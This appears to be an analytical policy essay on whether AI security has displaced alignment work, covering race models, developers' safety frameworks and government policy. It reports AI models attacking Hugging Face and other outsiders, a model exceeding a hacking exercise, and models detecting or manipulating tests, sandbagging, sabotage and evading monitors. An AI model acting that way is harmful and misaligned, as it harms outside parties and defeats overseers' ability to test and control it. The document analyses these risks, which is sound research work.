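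*Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains a mathematical version of Aschenbrenner's safety margin. In its model, each team has a level of skill and can give up some speed to take precautions. The fastest team builds the AI, and its precautions determine the chance of disaster. If the teams can see each other's skill and each considers losing as bad as a disaster, the leader can give up only as much speed as its lead over the next team, because giving up more would let that team overtake it. Two evenly matched teams therefore take no precautions.

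In this model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's abilities, which Roussel and colleagues call an information hazard. This is a safety argument for secrecy, since a leader unsure how close its rival is may not cut its precautions to the minimum. But secrecy also makes it harder for each side to check what the other is doing, which an agreement to slow down requires.

### An example with invented numbers

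A simple calculation shows how security could change the choice between racing and caution. The numbers are invented. Losses run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system, whoever built it. Let *q* be the chance that the rival is first, *m* the chance that the country's own system is misaligned if it is first, and *v* the same chance for the rival's system. *L* is the loss if the rival wins with an aligned system. Then:

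Expected loss = (1 − *q*)*m* + *q*[*v* + (1 − *v*)*L*]

The first part covers the cases in which the country builds superintelligence first, and the second covers those in which the rival does. Suppose *v* is 0.3 and *L* is 0.5, so the average loss from a rival's victory is 0.65. Suppose also that the country's own system has a 15 per cent chance of being misaligned if the country races (*m* = 0.15) and a 10 per cent chance if it is cautious (*m* = 0.10).

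| Security | Chance rival is first if the country races | Expected loss from racing | Chance rival is first if the country is cautious | Expected loss from caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra security | 10% | 0.200 | 30% | 0.265 |
| Extra security | 8% | 0.190 | 15% | 0.1825 |
| Extra security that helps a racer more | 5% | 0.175 | 15% | 0.1825 |

Without extra security, racing is the better choice. Caution makes the system safer, but it also triples the chance that the rival gets a powerful model first. The second row is based on the assumption that much of this added risk comes from theft, because longer testing gives spies more time to steal the model. Good security then reduces the risk of delay enough to make caution the better choice.

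In the third row, security protects a cautious country just as well but helps a racing one more. The expected loss from racing falls further, making racing the better policy again. With these values, caution is better only if it adds no more than about eight percentage points to the rival's chance of being first. Security lowers the expected loss in every case, but a government could follow the best security advice available and still have a reason to race.

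Beliefs about the risks can matter more than security, so two people who agree entirely about Chinese espionage can still disagree about racing. If racing carried a 30 per cent risk of misalignment instead of 15, its expected loss would be 0.335, and caution would be the better choice even with no extra security. Caution would also be better, with an expected loss of 0.1405 against 0.1585 for racing, if the rival's system were only as likely to be misaligned as that of a racing America (*v* = 0.15) and the loss from a rival victory with an aligned system were 0.1.

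Aschenbrenner assumed that China would be more reckless than the United States and might skip every precaution to win. There is little public evidence for or against this. Most of the well-documented cases of models attacking outsiders in 2026 involved American developers, but Chinese companies may have had similar incidents without making them public. A country that is behind has a reason to skip precautions, but that would also apply to the United States if it fell behind.

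The formula leaves out the risk of war and keeps the rival's behaviour fixed. If Werner is right that American speed makes China hurry, racing would reduce the rival's chance of being first by less than the example assumes, and could also make the rival's system more dangerous.

### Do leaders spend their leads on caution?

The formula also treats the United States as a single developer that can choose to be careful. In 2026, many people at the companies building the models said they couldn't make that choice alone.

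On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter later reached 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory could risk slowing alone.

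Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its models attacked Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". But in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major step towards AGI. The pause shows that a developer will give up some speed for safety even in close competition, though it followed a serious accident and is not an example of a company using a comfortable lead to slow down.

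The best-known call to slow down came on 12 September from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. One reason he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The other was his fear that within six to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

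In 2023, Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thought that "even an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner wanted the same amount of time, but he hoped to gain it by getting ahead of China, while Amodei wanted developers to slow down together.

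Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that this could provide time for safety without giving up America's lead. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

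Rivalry with China also limited how much Amodei was willing to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted to cooperate with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports. His outline for legislation included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one.

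Such a wait is one way to use a lead. If America were four months ahead, one wait would use up half to three-quarters of its lead, and two could use up all of it, unless China also waited or depended on copying American models. If security had extended the lead to a year, America would have time for four 90-day waits.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that companies could slow down by themselves. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, describes how Sacks questioned whether they needed government approval. Sacks later called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also suspicious, because Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. But Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and did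 not trust the industry to regulate itself.

Sacks's question is fair, particularly for Anthropic, which in February had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to act on its mission. But no laboratory can slow the industry by itself, because its American competitors are close behind. If Anthropic stopped for three months, OpenAI or Google might take its place, and the most advanced models would improve almost as fast as before. An agreement between the companies would avoid this, but Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

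Security against Chinese spies therefore isn't enough to give developers time for alignment. To use the country's lead over China for that work, the government would have to impose a common limit on the companies, or at least let them agree on one.

The companies kept asking for such limits. In December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. The government had shown little interest in using the lead this way. In late September, the White House reached a voluntary accord with leading technology companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

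Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for cooperation despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. The White House still took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but it would not let either check whether the other had slowed down.

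## Are developers' security promises more concrete than their alignment promises?

Because there is no common limit on speed, much depends on what each developer has promised to do on its own. Most of these promises are in safety frameworks, company policies that state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what protections will follow. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, and twelve companies had one by March 2026.

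If developers took theft more seriously than misalignment, they would probably make firmer promises about security than about alignment. A firm promise names a standard and a threat, lets outsiders check it, and states what happens if the developer falls short. Developers' security promises are clearer than their alignment promises about the standard and the threat, but little clearer about the consequences. Outsiders can also often see less of a company's security than of its alignment testing.

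### Thresholds and an implied pause

Anthropic (2026) describes its original Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model gained a particular dangerous capability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

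Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this to mean that the company would stop training or deploying models if its safeguards fell behind. But the policy always included an exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research centre GovAI. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

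The security plans soon became specific. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a list from October 2024 of 17 kinds of security control planned for ASL-3. For instance, staff would need a colleague's approval and a hardware key to access the weights, fake weights would serve as bait for intruders, and specialists would sweep the offices for listening devices. The list wasn't binding, but an auditor could have checked each item.

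In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its security promise, even though the promise was specific. The security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered. The new version excluded all insiders working for a state, and all sophisticated insiders whoever they worked for.

Anthropic explained that the models in question were dangerous mainly if large numbers of people could use them without safeguards. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than through theft. For models that could do AI research, the company worried about sabotage by the model, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. These are reasonable arguments, but after the change the promise no longer covered one of the most obvious ways for a spy service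 to steal a model. Outsiders could see exactly what Anthropic had given up because the earlier wording was precise.

Anthropic had also made one fairly specific promise about misalignment. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but acknowledged that reaching it was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised for its most capable models. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped its promise of an affirmative case.

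### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It also moved RAND's SL4, the security level meant to stop most standard operations by leading state services, from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic added that the US government now put competitiveness ahead of safety, so it had not provided the help the company had hoped for.

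The company had also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. This is a problem for security as well as alignment, because a company can say exactly what it will do when a model reaches a threshold and still not know whether one has.

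Anthropic's remaining reason was that some of the later requirements might be impossible for one company to meet, and it cited RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but Anthropic moved SL4. The better argument for that change is that paying for SL4 alone would put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else, because a company that stops selling its best product gets more attention than one that publicly reports high risks and then releases the model.

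They came to see the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards. And the company had not lowered any existing protection.

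Still, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also argued that if the real problem is collective action, the company should push harder for regulation. Amodei partly did this when he proposed legislation that autumn.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. One of them was the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

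### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

For models that could sabotage the company's work, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't do anything that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. At first, they may only need to show that the model isn't capable enough. As models improve, developers would probably need to combine measures such as limiting what models can reach inside the company, reviewing the code they write, monitoring them, and gathering evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive people. Anthropic itself plans only to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in regular Risk Reports. It expects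 to meet the recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The next threshold is automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

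At that point, Anthropic recommends that developers show that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. This would probably require security at about SL4. Developers should also show that their own staff, up to the chief executive, couldn't misuse the models, and that the models haven't acquired dangerous goals in training. By then AI might be doing much of the research that produces this evidence, so Anthropic warns that developers would have to consider whether the models had manipulated it.

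Anthropic's current plans for this threshold cover both problems, so the company doesn't treat security as a substitute for alignment. It promises ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also promises systematic alignment assessments, using interpretability and attempts to fool its own tests, and detailed records of AI development that would help it catch human and AI insiders.

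Under the SL4 recommendation, developers would protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by credible safety rules. Parties that followed such rules wouldn't need to treat each other as threats. If China joined a system of rules that worked, an American company could in principle meet the recommendation without defending itself against Chinese spies. The recommendation is based on what a thief might do with the weights, which fits the original safety argument for security better than the argument about national advantage.

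Anthropic also promises to use a lead for safety. If it has, or is about to have, a model that meets the automated research threshold, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this applies only if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", and only while it believes it has a significant lead. With OpenAI and Google so close behind, that condition would be very hard to meet. Anthropic also promises that if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match them or delay. Neither promise applies when competitors are close behind and lack strong safety measures, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest.

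### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework linked each dangerous capability to a RAND security level. It recommended SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that can fully automate it. The company called its approach to misalignment exploratory. Its first defence against a model that could reason well enough to undermine human control would be automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The company was still researching what to do about models that could get around such monitoring.

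The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used the company's own grades, "High" and "Critical", and did not specify a RAND security level. A model graded "High" for its ability to improve AI had to have stronger security controls. OpenAI described safeguards against misaligned models, but it classed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research topics, which did not trigger any requirements. It would halt development of a "Critical" model until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needed. But like Anthropic, it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection.

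Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026. The 2025 frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are therefore a better guide to how those companies approach the problem than to their latest wording.

| Promise | Standard | Threat | Can outsiders check? | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own security plan | Its own ASL-3 or better | Mainly non-state thieves | Hardly; it withholds details | It reports important changes |
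| Anthropic, security advice to industry | "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Thieves, "including those backed by top-tier states" | Yes, if independent reviewers get access | Nothing; "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Anthropic, own plan on sabotage by models | None; it will describe "capabilities and propensities" | Sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely | Partly, through published reports | Nothing fixed; "we cannot make guarantees" |
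| Anthropic, advice to industry on sabotage by models | A "strong argument" | The same | Partly; reviewers could judge the argument | Nothing fixed |
| Google DeepMind, security (2025) | RAND SL2 to SL4 | Thieves, up to state services | Hardly | Nothing fixed; the levels are recommendations |
| Google DeepMind, misalignment (2025) | None; monitoring comes first | A model that could undermine human control | Hardly | The company judges its own safety case |
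| OpenAI, security (2025) | Its own "High" standard | Theft of weights | Hardly | Development halts at "Critical" until standards exist |
| OpenAI, misalignment (2025) | None for its research topics | Sandbagging, undermining safeguards | Hardly | Nothing for its research topics |

The difference in standards appears across the industry. When METR compared the policies of twelve companies in 2025, it listed the security of model weights as a common element but had no separate element for alignment. The companies do discuss misalignment, often under capability thresholds or deployment safeguards.

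In the December 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, no company got better than a D for existential safety. That category includes companies' plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The grades support the view that alignment plans are weak, but the index did not grade security against state thieves separately, so it can't be used to compare the two.

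### Who can see whether a promise was kept?

A named standard doesn't help outsiders much if the company hides the evidence. Anthropic withholds some details of its planned security improvements, so it could announce in July 2027 that it had completed "a strong majority" of them without outsiders knowing which it had left out. The unfinished improvements might be the ones needed to keep out a spy service.

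A company can usually say more about how it tests for misalignment without helping a thief. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. Among them are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that a severe unknown fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. An outside researcher can dispute each claim. The report also lists the argument's weak points, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

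Anthropic also lists weight security among the measures that might block a misaligned model, along with sandboxes (sealed-off environments where a model can run code) and reviews of the code that models write.

Outside reviewers could check both kinds of promise if the company gave them access to the private evidence. But full outside reviews may be rare, because Anthropic has to commission one only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can also request one. The rules for reviewers are good, since they can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements with it.

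Security can also reduce scrutiny of safety inside the company. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. The others get a version with minimal redactions. The company said some information might be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely. This is a small example, since 200 readers are still a lot.

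Anthropic is also bringing in the outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will verify safety practices, report incidents, and track how much AI research the models do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Amodei wrote that some had begun work by November. If the evaluators can publish their findings, they could do more than any change of wording to make both sets of promises easier to check.

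### What happened to the alignment goal

A company might be more likely to withdraw a precise security promise than a vague alignment promise. If it has promised to reach SL4 by a certain date, anyone can see whether it missed the deadline, so it has a reason to withdraw the promise before then. It is hard to show that a company has failed to make a "strong argument", so it can leave that promise in place.

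The removal of SL4 from Anthropic's commitments fits this account, but a specific alignment goal ended similarly. In February 2026 the company aimed to make its checks on Claude more systematic by 1 October. It planned to examine a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training for conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the company's public description of how it wants the model to behave. It also planned to use interpretability in its alignment assessments and to test its methods on deliberately misaligned models.

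On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had kept the Constitution up to date and made interpretability an important part of its assessments. It had tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also stopped routinely checking training data against the Constitution, because the checks found nothing its existing reviews had missed. For the time being, it kept only the promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on a new version.

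Anthropic now has a security goal with a set date, but no such goal for alignment. It said it wanted more time to work out which alignment goals are most useful. On the same day, it expanded its main security goal to include the physical security of its data centres and the security of the platforms they run on.

This change is consistent with security work displacing alignment work, but doesn't establish it. Anthropic had done much of what it set out to do on alignment, and it said it was expanding the security goal because it was building more data centres of its own. It did not say that it had moved people or money from alignment to security. Without staffing and spending figures, the change is better evidence that the company finds security goals easier to write than that it cares less about alignment.

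Alignment promises can be withdrawn too, as Anthropic showed when it dropped the affirmative case in February. In both security and alignment, mostly the looser wording survived. Anthropic still recommends SL4 to the industry and aims for a strong majority of its security improvements, and it still recommends strong arguments about sabotage. In both areas, a precise promise is easier to enforce but also harder to keep.

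### Why alignment is harder to write down

Anthropic found a clear test for a different goal, which was to have an automated way of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the outside hackers it pays to look for them. It compared the two on eight questions about biological weapons, each tried against three generations of the filters that block dangerous requests. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the hackers had weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal met almost three months early.

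Alignment has no equivalent test. Anthropic's check of its training data found nothing new, which could mean the data was sound or the check was poor at finding problems. The company aimed to catch only conflicts egregious enough for Claude itself to detect. If Claude has a blind spot, it might miss the same problem in both the training data and its own behaviour.

Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will keep meeting its recommendation on sabotage, because models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

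Even when tests find a fault, someone has to decide how serious it must be to hold the model back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's hacking incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. Its assessments had therefore found the right kinds of fault before the incidents, though not how severe they could be. The company had no agreed level of severity at which such a fault should stop a release.

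Security standards partly avoid this difficulty by specifying what a company has to do, such as having two people approve operations on the weights, rather than what it has to achieve. Developers could write alignment promises the same way. They could commit to a minimum budget, as Williams and Freund suggest, or to running certain tests, giving outside reviewers time to repeat them, and delaying release if the reviewers disagree.

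Such promises would be easy to check, but their effect would be less clear. Engineers understand why requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder. They know much less about how far a month of alignment testing reduces the chance of a hidden fault. A company could meet every alignment requirement and still release a misaligned model. Fully meeting SL4 wouldn't guarantee that spies couldn't steal the weights either, but security specialists have decades of real attacks to learn from.

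### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met its automated research threshold, the point its policy had been written to prepare for. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. A day earlier, it had said it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

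Anthropic's recommendations for this threshold include security at about SL4 and a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals. It has not committed to either unilaterally. Its main security improvements are due in July 2027, almost eight months after the filing. Under the earlier policy, the announcement would at least have raised the question of whether to pause.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model to give researchers time to develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

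News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Johnson and Nolan, 2026) describes a delayed release, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes delayed training. Delaying a release protects customers and the public, but the company may still use the model internally, where a misaligned model could tamper with its successors. Delaying training postpones that danger too.

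The delay suggests that a company can slow down even when no written commitment forces it to. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors didn't punish the company, at least at first. But Anthropic set the length of the delay itself and will decide in January whether it has made enough progress.

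## Has misalignment lost ground in policy since 2024?

Governments have also been changing what they promise. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anyone who feared that security was replacing alignment could point out that both new names omit "safety". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* includes the heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security".

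### What the two institutes do now

Neither announcement of the new mandates mentions stolen model weights, which suggests that theft has not displaced misalignment. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists ways people might misuse AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It doesn't mention loss of control either, but the subjects it explicitly drops are bias and freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change".

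Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee in a letter that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. Kyle made the point near the end of the letter, which was mostly about weapons and crime, but it kept misalignment within the institute's remit.

The institute has since done a good deal of work on misalignment. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. In August 2026 it published its own account of how Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond a hacking exercise, and in November its directors warned the prime minister about loss of control. Neither the announcement nor Kyle's letter made the institute responsible for protecting companies' weights.

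The American change went further. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Few American officials in 2025 would have counted loss of control as a demonstrable risk. The centre would also compare American AI with adversaries' AI and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation.

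One of CAISI's tasks, looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", comes close to alignment research, but it covered only adversaries' AI systems. American models can have hidden faults too, and the tools for finding them would be much the same.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes the more favourable view that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. CAISI has kept testing models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and, with its British counterpart, Kimi K3. But both of these models are Chinese, and in March 2026 CNAS was still recommending that the centre add alignment to its work. The American centre is therefore a better example than the British one of misalignment losing ground. Even there, the new priorities were misuse, competition with China and the interests of industry, and did not include protecting laboratories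 from theft.

### The American AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has 30 sections of recommendations. Only one concerns the theft of American companies' AI, and its single action is to have the defence and homeland security departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help leading developers protect their work from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others".

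Another section calls for military and intelligence data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. The stated reason is that AI will handle some of the government's most sensitive data. The technical standards for these centres might later help companies protect their weights.

Much more of the plan deals with adversaries in other contexts. Three sections, containing seven actions, cover export controls and related measures, such as using location verification features in advanced chips. Under the plan, the government would also collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects, counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

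Interpretability and AI control get a section of their own, with three actions:

- The Pentagon's advanced research agency would run a development programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.
- The next national research plan would make the subject a priority.
- Agencies would invite academics to a hackathon to test AI systems for, among other things, transparency and security flaws.

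By this crude count, research useful for alignment does better than protection from theft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* puts this research "at the heart" of the plan, which overstates the importance of one section in 30. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* links it more modestly to the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in high-stakes national security work.

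That is also how the plan justifies the research. It says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to use where lives are at stake. The recommendations never mention loss of control. An agency that cared only about predictability might be satisfied with a misaligned model that had behaved well in every test.

The plan also encourages companies to publish model weights, arguing that open models help start-ups and academics and could spread American values abroad. Foreign intelligence services can download such models instead of stealing them. The plan leaves the decision to each developer, and the best American models have mostly stayed closed, but a government preoccupied with weight theft would probably not have encouraged publication.

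Theft became much more prominent in the White House memorandum of June 2026. The memorandum's instruction on theft covered the companies' best models, while its instruction on control covered only the agencies' own technology. This is the best textual evidence that theft has displaced misalignment in US policy, because officials who gave both problems equal weight would have asked how companies control their unreleased models as well as how they guard them. But work on control did not shrink between the two documents, even though theft gained more.

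### Legal duties in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 addresses both the security of model weights and how models behave. It requires large developers to publish an account of their weight security and oversight, and it makes companies report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days.

The definition of an incident is stricter about misalignment than about theft. Weight theft and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. But a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company might therefore have to report such deception within two weeks, but have nothing to report under this definition if it discovered that a foreign spy service had quietly stolen its weights.

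New York's legislature linked the two dangers even more closely in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which listed theft and "escape" of a model's weights in the same clause of its definition of a safety incident. A separate clause covered a model that acted on its own without a user's request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

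European law distinguishes more between security and loss of control. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. It has no equally explicit duty to prevent loss of control, which its introductory recitals mention as one of the risks such models may pose. The code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, fills much of the gap. It names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

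The code is still more specific about security than about loss of control. Its security measures include encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of the devices that hold them, and checking the backgrounds of staff who could get access. For loss of control, a signatory mostly has to assess the risk, decide what level is acceptable and justify its decision. Companies' own frameworks are also more specific about security.

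None of these laws supports the claim that theft has pushed misalignment out of legislation. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill in Congress, comes closer to supporting it, because the bill provides for a playbook against theft with no counterpart for misaligned models. But its sponsors did not remove a testing requirement to make room for the playbook, and there is little reason to expect every bill to cover both problems.

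### Where public money goes

Public spending is harder to compare, because governments rarely budget separately for protecting AI companies or for alignment. The clearest figure for alignment is about £15 million, the initial funding for the British institute's Alignment Project from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The project started five months after the institute changed its name, so the renaming did not stop public support for alignment research.

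In November 2026 the British government announced much larger sums. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review, the Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't say how the government will divide the money. Some of the testing could reveal misalignment, while the other spending would help hospitals survive an attack, whoever was responsible. The listed purposes don't include protecting a laboratory's weights.

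The US Action Plan gives no budget for its interpretability programme, and the June memorandum gives none for security research. If the US government built the secure data centres that Nevo proposed, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, it would be spending roughly a thousand times as much on security as Britain initially put into its alignment fund. Even that would not show that security had displaced alignment work, because the money could be new. Neither government's announcements mention cutting alignment work to pay for security.

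### Loss of control reaches the prime minister

Shortly before Andy Burnham became British prime minister in the summer of 2026, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham. Burnham then gave the AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The same article quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Asked about the warning in Parliament, Burnham said that AI "poses risks to our national security".

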